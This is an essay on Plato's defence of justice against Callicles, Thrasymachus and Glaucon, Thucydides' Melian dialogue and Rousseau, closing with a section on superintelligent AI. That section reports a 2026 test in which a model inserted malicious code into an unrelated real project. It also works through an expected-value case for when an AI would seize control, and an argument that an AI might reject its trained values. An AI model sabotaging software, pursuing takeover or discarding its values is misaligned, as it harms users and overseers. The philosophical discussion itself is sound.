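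Anderson thinks the brothers exclude only the benefits that people get because others recognise them as just. They ask what justice does to the soul, so they expect to hear about some of its effects. This reading fits their speeches well, but it fits Glaucon's list of goods less well, since exercise and medical treatment seem to benefit people whether or not anyone notices. Anderson replies that Greeks trained to win prizes, and wanted doctors to get them back to work or war. That is believable for athletes but much less so for patients, since Glaucon himself lists health as good for its own sake, and Anderson admits that the result is odd. But the brothers could still have meant to exclude only the benefits of recognition when they spoke about justice, even if Glaucon draws a broader distinction in his list of goods.

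According to Anderson, Plato learned from the failure of earlier defenders of justice and also borrowed from them. Hesiod had compared a just city with an unjust one, Prodicus a life of virtue with a life of vice, and the anonymous writer lawful cities with lawless ones. Glaucon uses the same kind of comparison in favour of injustice. Socrates uses it again in Book IX, but he compares what goes on inside two people.

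### Three parts of the soul

Socrates looks for justice in a city first, because it is bigger there and should be easier to see. His ideal city has three classes: rulers, soldiers who help them, and everyone who works for a living. He says it does the city no great harm if a carpenter and a cobbler swap tools, but it ruins the city if a rich tradesman uses his money or votes to force his way into the army, or a soldier does the same to get into government. He concludes that a city is just when each class does its own work (434a–c).

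To apply this to a person, he has to show that the soul also has parts. Plato's argument in Book IV begins with conflicts that people notice in themselves:

1. Nothing can do opposite things at the same time, in the same part of itself and in relation to the same thing.
2. Wanting a drink and refusing it are opposites.
3. A thirsty person sometimes wants a drink and refuses it at the same time.
4. So the part of the soul that wants the drink is not the part that refuses it.

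Socrates says that a spinning top's axis is still while its rim moves, though the top may seem to be still and moving at once. Similarly, a thirsty patient who has to fast before an operation wants water with one part of the soul, appetite, and refuses it with another, reason.

Socrates finds a third part of the soul in the story of Leontius, who saw some corpses lying outside the city wall and longed to look at them. He fought the desire for a while, then ran up to the bodies and angrily cursed his own eyes. His anger opposed his appetite, so it came from a different part. It is also different from reason, since small children get angry long before they can reason. Socrates calls this part *spirit*, and it cares about honour and winning.

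The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* discusses some problems with the argument. Thomas Hobbes explained inner conflict as a rapid alternation between desires, in which case the thirsty patient never wants and refuses the water at the same moment. Appetites also conflict, as when someone wants both to eat and to sleep, so the same reasoning might produce far more than three parts of the soul. But according to the article, a reader can reject the three parts and still accept much of Plato's reply to Glaucon. It may be enough that people have conflicting desires and that some are better guides than others.

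In a just person, reason knows what is good for each part of the soul and for the whole, and it rules. Spirit holds to reason's judgement about what to fear through pain and pleasure, and appetite accepts reason's rule. Justice is each part doing its own work. Socrates says justice concerns what a person does inside himself, not his outward actions (443c–d).

At the end of Book IV, Glaucon says that nobody thinks life is worth living with a ruined body, even with all the food, drink, wealth and power in the world. He thinks it would be absurd, then, to want to live with a ruined soul just because one could do whatever one liked (445a–b). The central claim of Plato's answer is that the power to do anything is worthless to someone whose wants are disordered. Callicles and Thrasymachus never considered this, because they assumed that a man who can do as he likes must be living well.

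### The man with a tyrant inside him

In Book IX, Plato tries to prove the claim by describing the most unjust kind of person. A young man's bad companions plant one overwhelming passion in him, which drives out whatever shame and good sense he has left. He spends his income on parties and lovers, then borrows. When the money runs out, he cheats his parents, and hits them if they resist. After that he breaks into houses and robs temples (573a–575a).

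Socrates says that such a soul will "least of all do what it wishes" (577e). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the reasons goes roughly like this:

1. An appetite without limits produces a new desire whenever something tempting appears.
2. Some of these desires are too hard to satisfy, and satisfying others would mean frustrating the rest.
3. So the man always has desires he can't satisfy, and feels poor however much he owns.
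4. He regrets his past failures and fears future ones.
5. So he is less able than anyone to do what he wants, and he is miserable.

More power may not help him. Suppose he has 10 desires and can satisfy 8 of them, but each one he satisfies creates two more. He is left with the 2 he couldn't satisfy and 16 new ones, or 18 in all. If he doubles his power and satisfies 16 of these, he is left with 34.

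Callicles could still answer the story of the leaking jars by saying that a man's own desires are not his master. Plato can reply with the divided soul, since one part of a person can enslave the others. Socrates says that in the tyrannical man the best and most reasonable part is a slave, while the smallest and maddest part rules (577d). The man gets some of what his appetite wants, but little of what he would want if he thought about it.

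Socrates adds that such a man is even worse off if he becomes an actual tyrant (578b–579e). He imagines that a god carries a rich man, his family and fifty slaves off to a wilderness where no free man can help him. At home the rich man did not fear his slaves, because the whole city would have defended him. Now he has to flatter them and promise them freedom, or they will kill him. A tyrant lives like this all the time, and cannot even travel abroad to see the sights as other citizens do. Socrates calls him "truly poor" in Benjamin Jowett's translation.

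This is a good answer to anyone who envies tyrants like the one Thrasymachus admired, but a poor one to Glaucon. His unjust man attempts only what he can get away with. He has friends, a good name and a good deal of self-control, and he would never beat his mother for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Socrates does not describe the best soul in the worst circumstances or the worst soul in the best, as Glaucon had asked. It adds that a lucky enough person who lives for money or honour may always be able to do what he wants. The philosopher is safer than such a man, because getting what he wants depends less on luck, but this does not show that the philosopher is happier.

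The just man on the rack also remains a difficulty. Someone in that much pain can't do much of what he wants either. The encyclopedia suggests that Socrates need not call him happy, only closer to happiness than the unjust man. That is a weaker claim than the one Socrates made to Thrasymachus, that whoever is just lives well and is happy, but it is still hard to believe of a man being tortured to death.

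### Whose pleasures are best?

Two further arguments compare the pleasures of different lives. They matter because someone might admit that a philosopher's desires are easier to satisfy, but think that money or power is so enjoyable that it is worth the risk. The first argument runs (580d–583a):

1. Each part of the soul has its own pleasure. Reason enjoys learning, spirit enjoys honour, and appetite enjoys money and what it buys.
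2. People whom reason, spirit or appetite rules each say that their own pleasure is the best.
3. The best judge is the one with the most experience, intelligence and skill in argument.
4. The philosopher has the most of all three.
5. So the philosopher is right that learning is the best pleasure.

Even if no philosopher has spent his adult life chasing money, according to the encyclopedia he still knows far more about a rich man's pleasures than the rich man knows about the philosopher's, since everybody has enjoyed food and drink since childhood. This is fair, but a good judge of arguments is not necessarily a good judge of what other people enjoy. Someone might study mathematics for years, understand it well, and still prefer making money. The argument also does not show that learning is *much* better, which it would have to be to make up for the just man's suffering.

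Socrates' last argument tries to show that the difference is enormous (583b–587e). He says there is a calm state between pleasure and pain, which people coming from pain mistake for pleasure, as the sick do when they say that nothing is sweeter than health. Most of the strongest bodily pleasures only relieve a pain such as hunger, while the pleasures of learning are real because they don't depend on such relief. He then calculates that a philosopher king lives 729 times more pleasantly than a tyrant. The tyrant is three steps from the man who loves money, who is three steps from the king, so Socrates multiplies 3 by 3 and cubes the result.

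Nothing in the argument justifies the cubing, and few readers will believe the figure. The distinction between relief and pleasure is more serious, but it does not prove all that Plato needs. A hungry man enjoys his dinner while he is eating it, even if Plato would call the experience relief. Power and fame can also please people who never suffered for lack of them, as a boy who becomes king without ever having wanted the throne may be delighted with it.

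### Would a well-ordered soul steal?

David Sachs argued in a 1963 paper that even if these arguments succeed, and a person is always better off when reason rules, Plato has not answered the question. Glaucon asked whether it is better to refrain from theft, murder and the like, and Socrates replied that it is better to have a well-ordered soul. This reply is irrelevant unless people with well-ordered souls refrain from such acts. Raphael Demos agreed in 1964 that proving that the just man is happy would not show that he behaves morally (quoted in *a community of parts*, a blog of reading notes, 2023).

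Plato noticed the gap, since Socrates asks whether a man with a soul like this would embezzle gold left with him, rob temples, betray his friends, commit adultery or neglect his parents (442e–443a). Glaucon says such a man would be the last to do any of these things. The only reason they give is that each part of the man's soul is doing its own work.

Reason's desires may supply a better answer. People mostly steal and kill for money, sex, revenge or power, and these motives belong to appetite and spirit. Socrates says in Book VI that when someone's desires flow strongly towards learning, they grow weaker elsewhere, like a stream diverted into another channel (485d). A person who cares mainly about understanding has little interest in his neighbour's money. He also doesn't have to take understanding from anyone else, since two people can know the same theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of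 Philosophy finds Thrasymachus' zero-sum view of good things in Glaucon's speech too. If the good that reason most desires is not zero-sum, much of the motive for injustice disappears.

But not all injustice comes from a disordered soul. A scholar who needs books, food and free time might calmly embezzle an orphan's inheritance to pay for twenty years of study. His soul could be in excellent order, with reason planning the theft, spirit keeping his nerve steady and his appetites modest. Plato could reply that reason in the full sense knows what is really good, and so would not plan this. But then he has to show that stealing from orphans is bad for the thief without appealing to the order of the thief's soul.

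Justice also requires people to do things for others, and reason's desires can interfere with this. The philosophers of the ideal city would rather study than govern. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's count, Socrates says eight times that somebody will have to compel them to rule. Their love of learning keeps them from grabbing power but also tempts them to neglect a duty. The encyclopedia suggests that they rule because they are just and the law requires it, so something besides the love of learning must motivate them.

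Some scholars look for the missing link in what philosophers know. Philosophers who understand the perfect order of the Forms, the unchanging realities they study, may want to create a similar order around them, and so help other people. But Plato never clearly says that they will, and this motive would not explain why non-philosophers should be just.

Others look to upbringing, since Books II and III describe a long education in poetry and music that teaches children to love what is fine and hate what is shameful before they can give reasons. If only such an education produces an ordered soul, everyone with an ordered soul will also have learned to behave justly. This would close the gap, but Plato assumes that no other upbringing could produce an ordered soul. A family of careful thieves might teach its children patience, courage and moderation, but also to rob strangers whenever it was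 safe. Socrates would have to show that these children's souls were disordered, even though they might seem calm.

The reply to Sachs therefore shows that someone who cares most about understanding is unlikely to become a tyrant or a burglar, but it does not prove that he will always be just. A defence of justice that is supposed to hold even for a just man on the rack needs that proof.

### Prichard: the wrong kind of reason

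The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought the whole project was a mistake. In a 1912 essay, he argued that if someone doubts whether he ought to do his duty, proving that doing it is good for him may make him *want* to do it, but doesn't show that he *ought* to. Suppose a man asks why he should repay a loan, and a friend tells him that honest people sleep better. This may persuade him to repay it, but he ought to repay it because he borrowed the money, even if he would sleep badly afterward.

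Plato's defenders can answer that Socrates does not treat justice as a means to happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that for him acting justly may be the same as being happy, so that someone who is just for its own sake is not after anything else. This meets part of the objection, since the just person need not be thinking about his own advantage. But it still explains what is wrong with robbing a traveller by what robbery does to the robber's soul, whereas most people would think first of the harm to the traveller.

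It is also fair to say that Glaucon asked about happiness and Socrates answered him. According to Anderson, one survey of the replies to Prichard accepts some of them but also finds some merit in his main claim. Plato can give a selfish person a reason to be just, which is worth having, without explaining why injustice is wrong.

Prichard's point also limits how much a defender of justice loses if Plato's arguments fail. Those arguments oppose the claim about self-interest, that injustice benefits anyone who can get away with it. If that claim were true, the shepherd would have benefited from killing the king, but he would still have had no right to the throne.

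## What the arguments share and where they differ

Most of the speakers who defend the stronger do not claim that strength makes conduct just. Glaucon, for example, describes a shepherd who gains a throne by murder, but never says that the shepherd had a right to it. The table compares five positions, including the one Glaucon puts forward for Socrates to refute.

| | Claims made | Who counts as strong | Good sought | Agents |
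|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envoys at Melos | Fact, necessity | The city with more military power | Safety and profit for the empire | States |
| Antiphon | Self-interest | Nobody in particular, since anyone can break the law unseen | Pleasure and freedom from pain | Individuals |
| Callicles | Fact, right, self-interest, debunking | Brave and intelligent men who can carry out their plans | Power and the satisfaction of large appetites | Individuals, with states as evidence |
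| Thrasymachus | Fact, self-interest, debunking | Whoever governs the city | Wealth and power | Rulers and subjects within a city |
| Glaucon | Self-interest, mild debunking | Anyone who can wrong others without being wronged | Money, sex and power | Individuals |

Callicles claims that the strong do in fact rule the weak only among animals and between states, because he thinks that inside cities the weak have tamed the strong. The conduct he recommends is unjust only in the ordinary sense of the word. Glaucon's debunking of justice is mild because, on his account, justice serves the people who agree to it.

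Callicles and the envoys, whom readers often pair, disagree about whether the strong always rule. The envoys say that they do wherever they have power, while Callicles complains that gifted men often don't rule at all. He would have no reason to complain if nature compelled such men to rule.

Callicles and Thrasymachus disagree less than they seem to, at least about democratic Athens, where both would say that the law serves the many. Thrasymachus calls the many the stronger because they govern, while Callicles calls them weak because each of them is inferior to the man they hold down.

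### Only Callicles claims a right

Of the five, only Callicles plainly says that it is just for the strong to have more than the weak and to rule them, though a few other passages come close.

In Crawley's translation of Thucydides, the Athenians who spoke at Sparta before the war say that they believed themselves "worthy of our position", and that Sparta thought so too until its own interests led it to start talking about justice. They base this claim to deserve the empire on what Athens did against Persia and on its restraint since then, not on its strength. A city that deserves its empire because it behaves well can lose its claim by behaving badly, however strong it is.

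The Athenian envoys at Melos never describe the attack on the island as brave or virtuous. Kokaz (2001), in *Moderating power*, contrasts them with the citizens of Corcyra, where civil war broke out in 427 BCE. Thucydides says that people there changed the meanings of words, so that reckless aggression became courage and moderation became an excuse for cowardice.

Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Does the Melian Dialogue serve as an emphatic continuation of Pericles' imperialist policy?*, writes that the Athenians' conquests validate the views of Thrasymachus and Callicles. But a conquest is at most an example of the strong ruling the weak, so it cannot confirm Callicles' view that such rule is just. It has even less to do with Thrasymachus, who was talking about the laws governments make for their own subjects.

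Thrasymachus admires the tyrant but still calls him unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of people who ask why they should be moral. Some, like Thrasymachus, doubt that moral rules have any authority, while others, like Callicles, have ideals that conflict with ordinary morality. According to the encyclopedia, this makes Callicles less of a threat to Plato than he might have been, because his position depends on a whole theory of human nature, virtue and the good that Plato thinks he can show is false, whereas Thrasymachus offers much less to refute.

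Anderson sorts the Greek authors differently, into "Friends of Justice", who think a just life is the prudent one, and "Moral Cynics", who think selective injustice is more prudent. This division suits a debate that was mostly about whether justice benefits the just person. Antiphon (as Anderson reads him), Thrasymachus and the position Glaucon describes all fall on the Cynics' side. Callicles fits less well, because he thinks the man who tramples on the laws acts justly as well as profitably.

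### Did these authors influence one another?

Callicles and the envoys both connect law with nature, so Plato may have had Thucydides in mind. *greek of week nomos and physis pt 3* (2007), a blog post on the Greek of the *Gorgias*, calls Callicles' "law of nature" (483e) the first appearance of the term and points to the earlier parallel at Thucydides 5.105. The envoys use both words but never join them in a single phrase, as Callicles does. In a note to his 1925 translation of the *Gorgias*, W. R. M. Lamb says that Callicles "boldly" stretches *nomos*, which has so far meant man-made law, to cover any general rule or principle.

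The envoys and Callicles also use similar wording. The envoys say that they did not lay down the law they follow, and Callicles says that his law is perhaps not the one we lay down. Both use forms of the Greek verb *tithenai*, but this was the ordinary verb for making laws, so two writers could easily have chosen it independently.

Thucydides probably died around 400 BCE, before Plato wrote the *Gorgias*, so Plato could have borrowed from him but not the other way round. They could also have drawn on a common source, such as the sophist Gorgias' remark that the stronger naturally rule the weaker.

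Callicles' appeal to relations between states also recalls Melos, but he uses the behaviour of animals and states to argue about a man inside a city, whereas the envoys use the behaviour of gods and human beings to argue about a city. He also takes his examples from Persia, although he is an Athenian and Athens had an empire, so if Plato wanted his readers to think of Melos, he gave them little help. The conquest of Melos would have been a better example for Callicles than Xerxes' invasion of Greece, which failed.

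Some ancient biographers report a more direct connection between Thucydides and the sophists. Philostratus, in *Lives of the Sophists* (translated by Wilmer Cave Wright, 1922), says that Gorgias "enthralled" Thucydides and Pericles when they were well on in years. But Philostratus wrote more than six centuries later, and his account fits the dates poorly. Gorgias made his famous visit to Athens in 427 BCE, two years after Pericles died, when Thucydides was probably in his thirties. Marcellinus, in his *Life of Thucydides* (translated by Timothy Burns, 2018), reports only that Thucydides imitated the way Gorgias balanced and contrasted his words, which does not show that he shared Gorgias's opinions about power.

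Marcellinus says that Antiphon taught Thucydides rhetoric. *X. Antiphon*, a collection of ancient evidence, lists several other authors who agree, but one, Sopater, says that Antiphon was the student of Thucydides. The story may have started as a guess. In his eighth book, Thucydides praises Antiphon, saying that nobody up to that time had made a better speech in his own defence on a capital charge. The ancient critic Caecilius inferred from this praise that Antiphon had been Thucydides' teacher.

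Caecilius' inference that Thucydides studied with Antiphon survives in a *Life of Antiphon* that ancient scribes copied among Plutarch's works, though almost nobody now thinks Plutarch wrote it. *Notes on pseudo-Plutarch's Life of Antiphon* (2009) argues that this biography is more reliable than modern scholars have thought and preserves a genuine tradition. But the biography could report Caecilius' inference accurately even if the inference was wrong. Even if Thucydides did study with Antiphon, he would have learned rhetoric, and his teacher may not be the Antiphon who wrote *On Truth*.

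The case for Antiphon's influence on Plato may be stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one can read Thrasymachus, Callicles and Glaucon as Plato's attempt to separate three positions that Antiphon had conflated. On this reading, Thrasymachus makes the cynical observations about society, Callicles appeals to nature, and Glaucon presents the idea that everyone has reason to cheat. This division helps show how the three differ, whether or not Plato was thinking of Antiphon.

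The form of the Melian conference also reminds readers of Plato. Anastasopoulos quotes Colin Macleod, who thought the conference combined the practicality of a public speech with the precision of philosophical argument. Daniel Boyarin compares its opening, where the two sides agree to do without long speeches, with the passages in which Socrates insists on short questions and answers. Thucydides cannot have been imitating Plato's dialogues, which were not yet written, and Anastasopoulos thinks tragedy is more likely to have influenced him. Thucydides and Plato could also both have been imitating real arguments, since Greeks debated this way before anyone wrote it down.

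Writing the envoys' speeches does not show that Thucydides agreed with them, just as Plato wrote Callicles' speeches without agreeing with him. Kokaz argues that scholars who find Thucydides' own theory in the envoys' words turn him "too much into a sophist". Thucydides also has Hermocrates argue that it is as natural to resist as to rule.

Thucydides and Plato probably drew on the same debates, and Plato may have remembered 5.105 when he wrote Callicles' speech. But people can break Callicles' law and cannot break the envoys', so even if Plato took the idea from Thucydides, he changed its meaning.

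### From what happens to what is just

Callicles infers what is just from what happens among animals and states. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality slip from saying what *is* to saying what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take him to mean that no conclusion about what ought to happen follows from premises that only describe what happens.

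Applied to Callicles, the objection is that observation cannot support his premise that nature shows us what is just. Someone could observe every theft among animals without learning whether theft is just.

The other speakers have less trouble with Hume because they claim less. Glaucon starts from a value judgment, that it is good by nature to wrong others. One can doubt this, but he does not derive it from how people behave. Thrasymachus takes it for granted that wealth and power are good. The envoys do argue from the fact that Athens is stronger to the advice that Melos ought to submit, but they must assume that the Melians should value safety above everything else, and the Melians do not.

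Plato and other ancient moralists also argued from nature, so Socrates could hardly have used Hume's objection to deriving "ought" from "is" against Callicles without damaging his own case. But this does not make Callicles' inference any better, since they could all have been making the same mistake.

Aristotle's appeal to nature also differs from Callicles'. Aristotle asks what human beings are *for*, as one might ask what a heart is for. Hearts often fail naturally, but failing isn't their purpose, so Aristotle can say that some things that happen in nature are defects. Callicles goes by what strong animals and states generally do, so he has no similar way to tell a defect from a standard.

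Suppose Callicles adopted Aristotle's method and said that a lion lives well by hunting and a gifted man by ruling. At most, this would show that hunting is good for the lion. The deer would not owe the lion a meal and would do nothing wrong by running away. The argument would support the claim of self-interest but not the claim of right.

### Choosing the evidence

Even if nature were a guide to justice, Callicles would have to explain which parts of it we should follow. He compares the strong man to a lion, but lions live in groups, and lionesses often hunt together and nurse one another's cubs. Wolves hunt in packs, and a worker bee will die defending the hive.

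States cooperate too. Xerxes lost to an alliance of about thirty Greek cities, and even the Athenian empire began as an alliance. When Hermocrates urged the Sicilians to unite, they made peace with one another and the Athenian fleet went home. Kokaz quotes the historian Robert Connor, who says that in Hermocrates' speech the law of the stronger "becomes an injunction for the weaker to unite".

None of this proves that justice is natural. Several of the cities that had united against Xerxes were soon fighting one another, and Athens turned its allies into subjects. Lionesses share a kill with one another, but they still prey on zebras. If animals and states both cooperate and prey on others, we cannot learn which behavior to copy just by watching them.

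Callicles might reply that alliances depend on oaths and treaties, which are conventions, so they are not evidence of what is natural. He would then need to find people who live without conventions. Some readers of Thucydides think they have found such people in cities where law broke down. Arlene Saxonhouse, whom Kokaz criticises, takes the civil war at Corcyra and the plague that struck Athens in 430 BCE as the best evidence of what Thucydides thought people are like by nature.

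Kokaz objects that lawlessness was part of what people suffered in the plague. Thucydides says that they stopped caring about religion and law because the disaster was so overwhelming that they did not know what would happen to them next. People who expect to die within a week may well behave differently from people who expect to grow old, but that does not make their behaviour more natural. Not everyone behaved badly, either, since Thucydides also describes people who were ashamed to stay away from sick friends, went to look after them, and died.

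### A title that changes hands

The envoys count as strong whoever has the power at the time, and this can change quickly. If power had given Athens a right to rule, Athens lost that right when it surrendered to Sparta in 404 BCE, twelve years after the conquest of Melos. The Melians had warned the envoys, in Crawley's translation of Thucydides, that the fall of Athens would be "a signal for the heaviest vengeance". The historian Xenophon says that the Athenians were afraid of suffering what they had done to the Melians and others. But the envoys had been right that Sparta would not be so terrible. Some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy the city, but the Spartans refused and made it pull down its walls and give up most of its ships.

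The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought this was enough to refute the whole idea of a right of the strongest. His argument in *The Social Contract* (1762, book 1, chapter 3) goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that force creates right.
2. Then whoever overcomes the first force also takes over its right.
3. So as soon as people can disobey safely, they have a right to disobey.
4. So this right never requires anyone to do what force is not already making them do.
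5. So the word "right" adds nothing to "force".

Rousseau gives the example of a robber who surprises him at the edge of a wood. He has to hand over his purse, because the robber's pistol is also a kind of power. But if he could keep the purse hidden, he would have no duty to give it up. A real right still binds others when its holder can't enforce it. If I owe a neighbour money, I still owe it when he is too ill to collect it.

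If the weak resist and succeed, then they were the stronger and had the right all along, so they cannot have had a duty not to resist. Giving the right to whoever won the last war, even if he has grown weak since, avoids this problem but relies on a rule that winners may keep what they have won. Strength alone does not explain why anybody should respect that rule.

Rousseau's objection is strong against anyone who says that right belongs to whoever is winning, but Callicles ends up defining the superior as brave and intelligent men. Such a man could keep his right to rule even while other people held him down, so the objection would not apply. But his right would then come from merit rather than might, and Callicles would have to explain why merit entitles anyone to other people's property.

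The objection does not apply to Thrasymachus, who never says that rulers have a right to be obeyed. He would probably have agreed with another remark in the same chapter, that the strongest man is never strong enough to remain master forever unless he turns force into right and obedience into duty. This is very close to his own account of why governments call their laws just.

The different meanings of "stronger" also make it easy to combine the envoys' argument with Callicles' and get more than either of them established:

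1. The stronger always rule.
2. It is just for the stronger to rule.
3. So whoever rules does so justly.

The envoys supply the premise that the stronger rule, and Callicles the premise that they should. But by "stronger" the envoys mean those with the most power, while Callicles means the bravest and most intelligent. If the stronger are those with the most power, Callicles' reasons don't support his premise. If they are the bravest and most intelligent, the envoys' premise is false, as Callicles himself complains.

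## Would a very capable reasoner accept the doctrine?

A very capable reasoner would not combine the envoys' argument with Callicles'. It is harder to say what such a reasoner would do with power of its own. Philosophers have taken this up in recent years because of artificial intelligence (AI), and especially the possibility of a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any human being. It helps to keep three questions apart:

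- Would intelligence reveal that the strong have a right to rule?
- Would a powerful agent dominate others for the sake of goals it already had?
- Would an agent give up its values if it learned why its makers had chosen them?

A burglar needs no theory of natural justice, so an agent could reject everything Callicles says and still take whatever it wanted.

### Would intelligence reveal a right of the strong?

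A reasoner, however capable, cannot discover that the strong have a right to rule unless they have one. Callicles thought natural justice was plain to everyone, so he should expect a more capable reasoner to see it more clearly. Plato should expect the same reasoner to see that Callicles is wrong. If nothing is just by nature, as the materialists in the *Laws* held, no reasoner could discover a natural right to rule.

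More knowledge of nature would not help Callicles much, since someone who knew everything about lions would still have to decide which of their habits to copy. A superintelligence might find a better argument for the claim of right, but the arguments in Thucydides and Plato give it no reason to accept the claim.

Other people hope that intelligence would make an AI just. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses an argument of this kind from Olle Häggström:

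1. There are objective moral truths.
2. It is possible to know them, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

Socrates would have liked this argument, since he says in the *Gorgias* that nobody does wrong willingly (509e). Its premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% did the same for moral internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. But the conclusion is reassuring only if the moral truths are the ones we hope for. If Callicles were right about them, the same argument would show that a superintelligence would want more than its share.

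Dung thinks the argument misunderstands internalism. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give friends good moral advice, but feel no wish to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say the professor is not making genuine moral judgements, because those would come with some motivation. A superintelligence could be like the professor. If it declared that killing is wrong and then killed everybody, internalism would imply only that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, and Dung remarks that this "is not comforting".

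In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's AI model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people.

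### Would it dominate others anyway?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill in finding ways to reach goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. Bostrom called his claim the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, where a point can be high on one and anywhere on the other. In his best-known example, a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

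In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense. They object to a common argument that combines the thesis with the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control, and concludes that AI could wipe out humanity. They think "intelligence" changes meaning between the two premises, much as "stronger" does when one combines the envoys' argument with Callicles'. In their view, an AI would need general intelligence like ours to escape human control, and that includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it.

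To illustrate this, Müller and Cannon imagine an enormously improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a program suppose it could work out that dominating the world would improve its chances of winning, but not that domination might make others suffer or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason to think its reasoning would be limited in this way.

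Their list of thoughts mixes facts with values, though the line does look arbitrary. Stabbing hurts people, and a program able to outwit humanity would have to know a great many such facts about them. It could probably also produce the sentence "one should not stab people", but neither knowing the facts nor producing the sentence would make it care.

This is roughly Dung's reply. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals but not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence might be the best moral philosopher in the world and still want only paperclips. It would also have a reason to keep that goal. In a summary of the paper, Dung compares it to a footballer who wants the team to win. A footballer who stopped wanting this might join the other side, which would make the team less likely to win, so the footballer has a reason to keep wanting it.

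But people do reconsider their final goals, as Müller and Cannon point out. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody reasons their way out of. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food on principle. Dung has a better answer based on reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many AI systems. The system tries things out, gets a score called a reward, and gradually changes to score higher. Developers can reward nearly anything. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles forever, which takes skill but achieves nothing the designers wanted. In such systems, the reward seems to fix the goal, and intelligence only makes the system better at reaching it.

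Dung admits that this may not hold for every kind of AI. Nobody knows whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real tasks under any reward whatsoever, and if a system learned in some other way, its goals are harder to identify.

The orthogonality thesis also concerns only what is possible. Peter Railton, whom Dung cites, suggests that learning to notice what matters morally may be closely connected to learning in general. If so, most superintelligences might turn out decent even if a few did not. Dung also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, and adds that most outstanding researchers soon left. But many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and in danger, so their departure is weak evidence that intelligence improves moral judgement.

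People usually cite the thesis as a warning that intelligence will not make an AI just. It also implies that intelligence will not give an AI the enormous appetites that Callicles admired. A superintelligence might want only to keep one lake clean, whereas Glaucon said that every creature by nature pursues its own advantage. The thesis also limits the envoys' law that the powerful always rule, which could hold for gods and human beings but would not hold for every possible mind. If goals can vary so widely, an agent as powerful as Athens could leave Melos alone because it had no use for the island.

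Power is useful for almost any goal. Steve Omohundro, whom Müller and Cannon discuss, imagines a computer whose only goal is to play chess well. It might calculate that more computing power and a secure supply of electricity would improve its play, and that the safest plan was to kill everyone who might interfere. For such a machine, ruling would be only a means to that goal. The Athenians at Melos likewise gave safety and profit as their reasons for ruling.

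Whether domination is worth it depends on the agent's strength as well as its goal. Suppose an AI can achieve 80% of what it wants by cooperating with people, 100% by seizing control, and nothing if it tries to seize control and fails. Trying is the better plan only if its chance of success is above 80%. If the chance is 30%, the AI can expect to achieve only 30% of what it wants by trying, so it cooperates. If the chance is 99%, it does better to try to seize control, and it needs other people's goodwill no more than the man of adamant would if he really were unbeatable.

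But if the AI wants people to run their own affairs, even a successful takeover might achieve only 10% of what it wants, so it would do better to cooperate however strong it was. Strength therefore makes domination attractive only to an agent with the wrong goals, and even if such an agent were certain to win, that would not make the takeover just.

### Would it see through its own values?

An AI could suspect that its values serve whoever gave them to it, as Thrasymachus said of laws. One philosopher has recently argued that this might undo the training of a very capable system:

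1. An AI's makers choose its values and train it to have them.
2. The makers have interests of their own, and these values serve them.
3. The AI can find out both of these things.
4. Training would make the values seem right to it whether or not they were right.
5. So the fact that they seem right gives it no reason to keep them.
6. So it needs either an answer to Thrasymachus or a reason to be moral that comes from outside morality.

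The makers could also train the AI to keep its values without a reason, but it could then ask whom that training served. When asked to justify its values, Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 endorsed them but added that training might have inclined it to accept the results. Callicles' story about the lion cubs also fits this case, since the makers tame the AI early and it may later become much stronger than they are.

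The argument gives an AI a reason to examine its values, but not to reject them. A company may train its AI not to help poisoners because it fears lawsuits, but poisoning people would still be wrong. The AI could ask who else benefits from each value. A habit of never criticising the company's products would benefit few people outside the company, while a refusal to help poisoners protects nearly everyone, as laws against theft do. The AI would also have to suspect any appetite for power it found in itself, because that probably came from training too.

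Human beings usually have a reason outside morality to be moral, because injustice brings punishment and a bad name. Nobody could punish a sufficiently powerful AI. The philosopher therefore draws on Plato's argument that injustice ruins the order of a man's own soul, and proposes that developers train an AI to see its own welfare as depending on being moral. The AI would then have a selfish reason to be just. The proposal does not require that AI systems really have welfare, since it concerns only what the AI takes its welfare to be.

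Plato had to take human nature as he found it, and he could not prove that everyone is better off being just. Developers have some control over what an AI is like, so they might be able to make one that is better off being just.

Several critics have replied. One doubts that a well-built AI would find the question troubling, and gives the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that tries to maximize its score on a fixed measure. If someone asked AIXI why it should care about its score, it would simply work out which answer would raise the score. The philosopher accepts this, but thinks that today's language models are more like people, who judge what to do by several standards.

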